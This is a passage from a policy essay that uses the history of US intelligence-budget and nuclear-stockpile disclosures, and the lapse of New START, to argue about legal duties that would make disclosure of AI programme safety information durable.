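Comparing the budget and warhead totals suggests that a legal duty makes disclosure last. The US government has kept publishing the intelligence total through several changes of president, but has published the warhead total only intermittently. However, the Pentagon has published a separate total for military intelligence for every year since 2007, although no law requires it. According to The Dallas Express, defence officials judged that the figure put no classified activity at risk. Officials may keep disclosing information because doing so does them no harm, but disclosing safety incidents at an AI programme would harm them.

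Disclosure agreements between rivals can also fail. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their deployed nuclear forces and carried out 328 inspections. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States published its last force totals under the treaty that May. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

Earlier disclosures keep some of their value after a government returns to secrecy, because it can't take them back. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, recall that the official total of 3,748 warheads was only 40 above their own estimate, even though the government had released nothing for the two previous years. The stockpile was fairly easy to estimate because it had shrunk by only two warheads in three years, but an estimate of an AI model's abilities might be badly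 wrong within months.

Congress could make a reversal harder by putting the duty to disclose in law and letting outsiders sue if an agency missed a deadline. It could also require an administration that stopped publishing information to announce and explain the decision, as British ministers did in 2021. In 2019, American officials refused to disclose the size of the 2018 nuclear stockpile in a letter to the Federation of American Scientists, which had asked for the number. They said only that they could not declassify the information "at this time". *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile* (Aftergood, 2019) made the refusal public.
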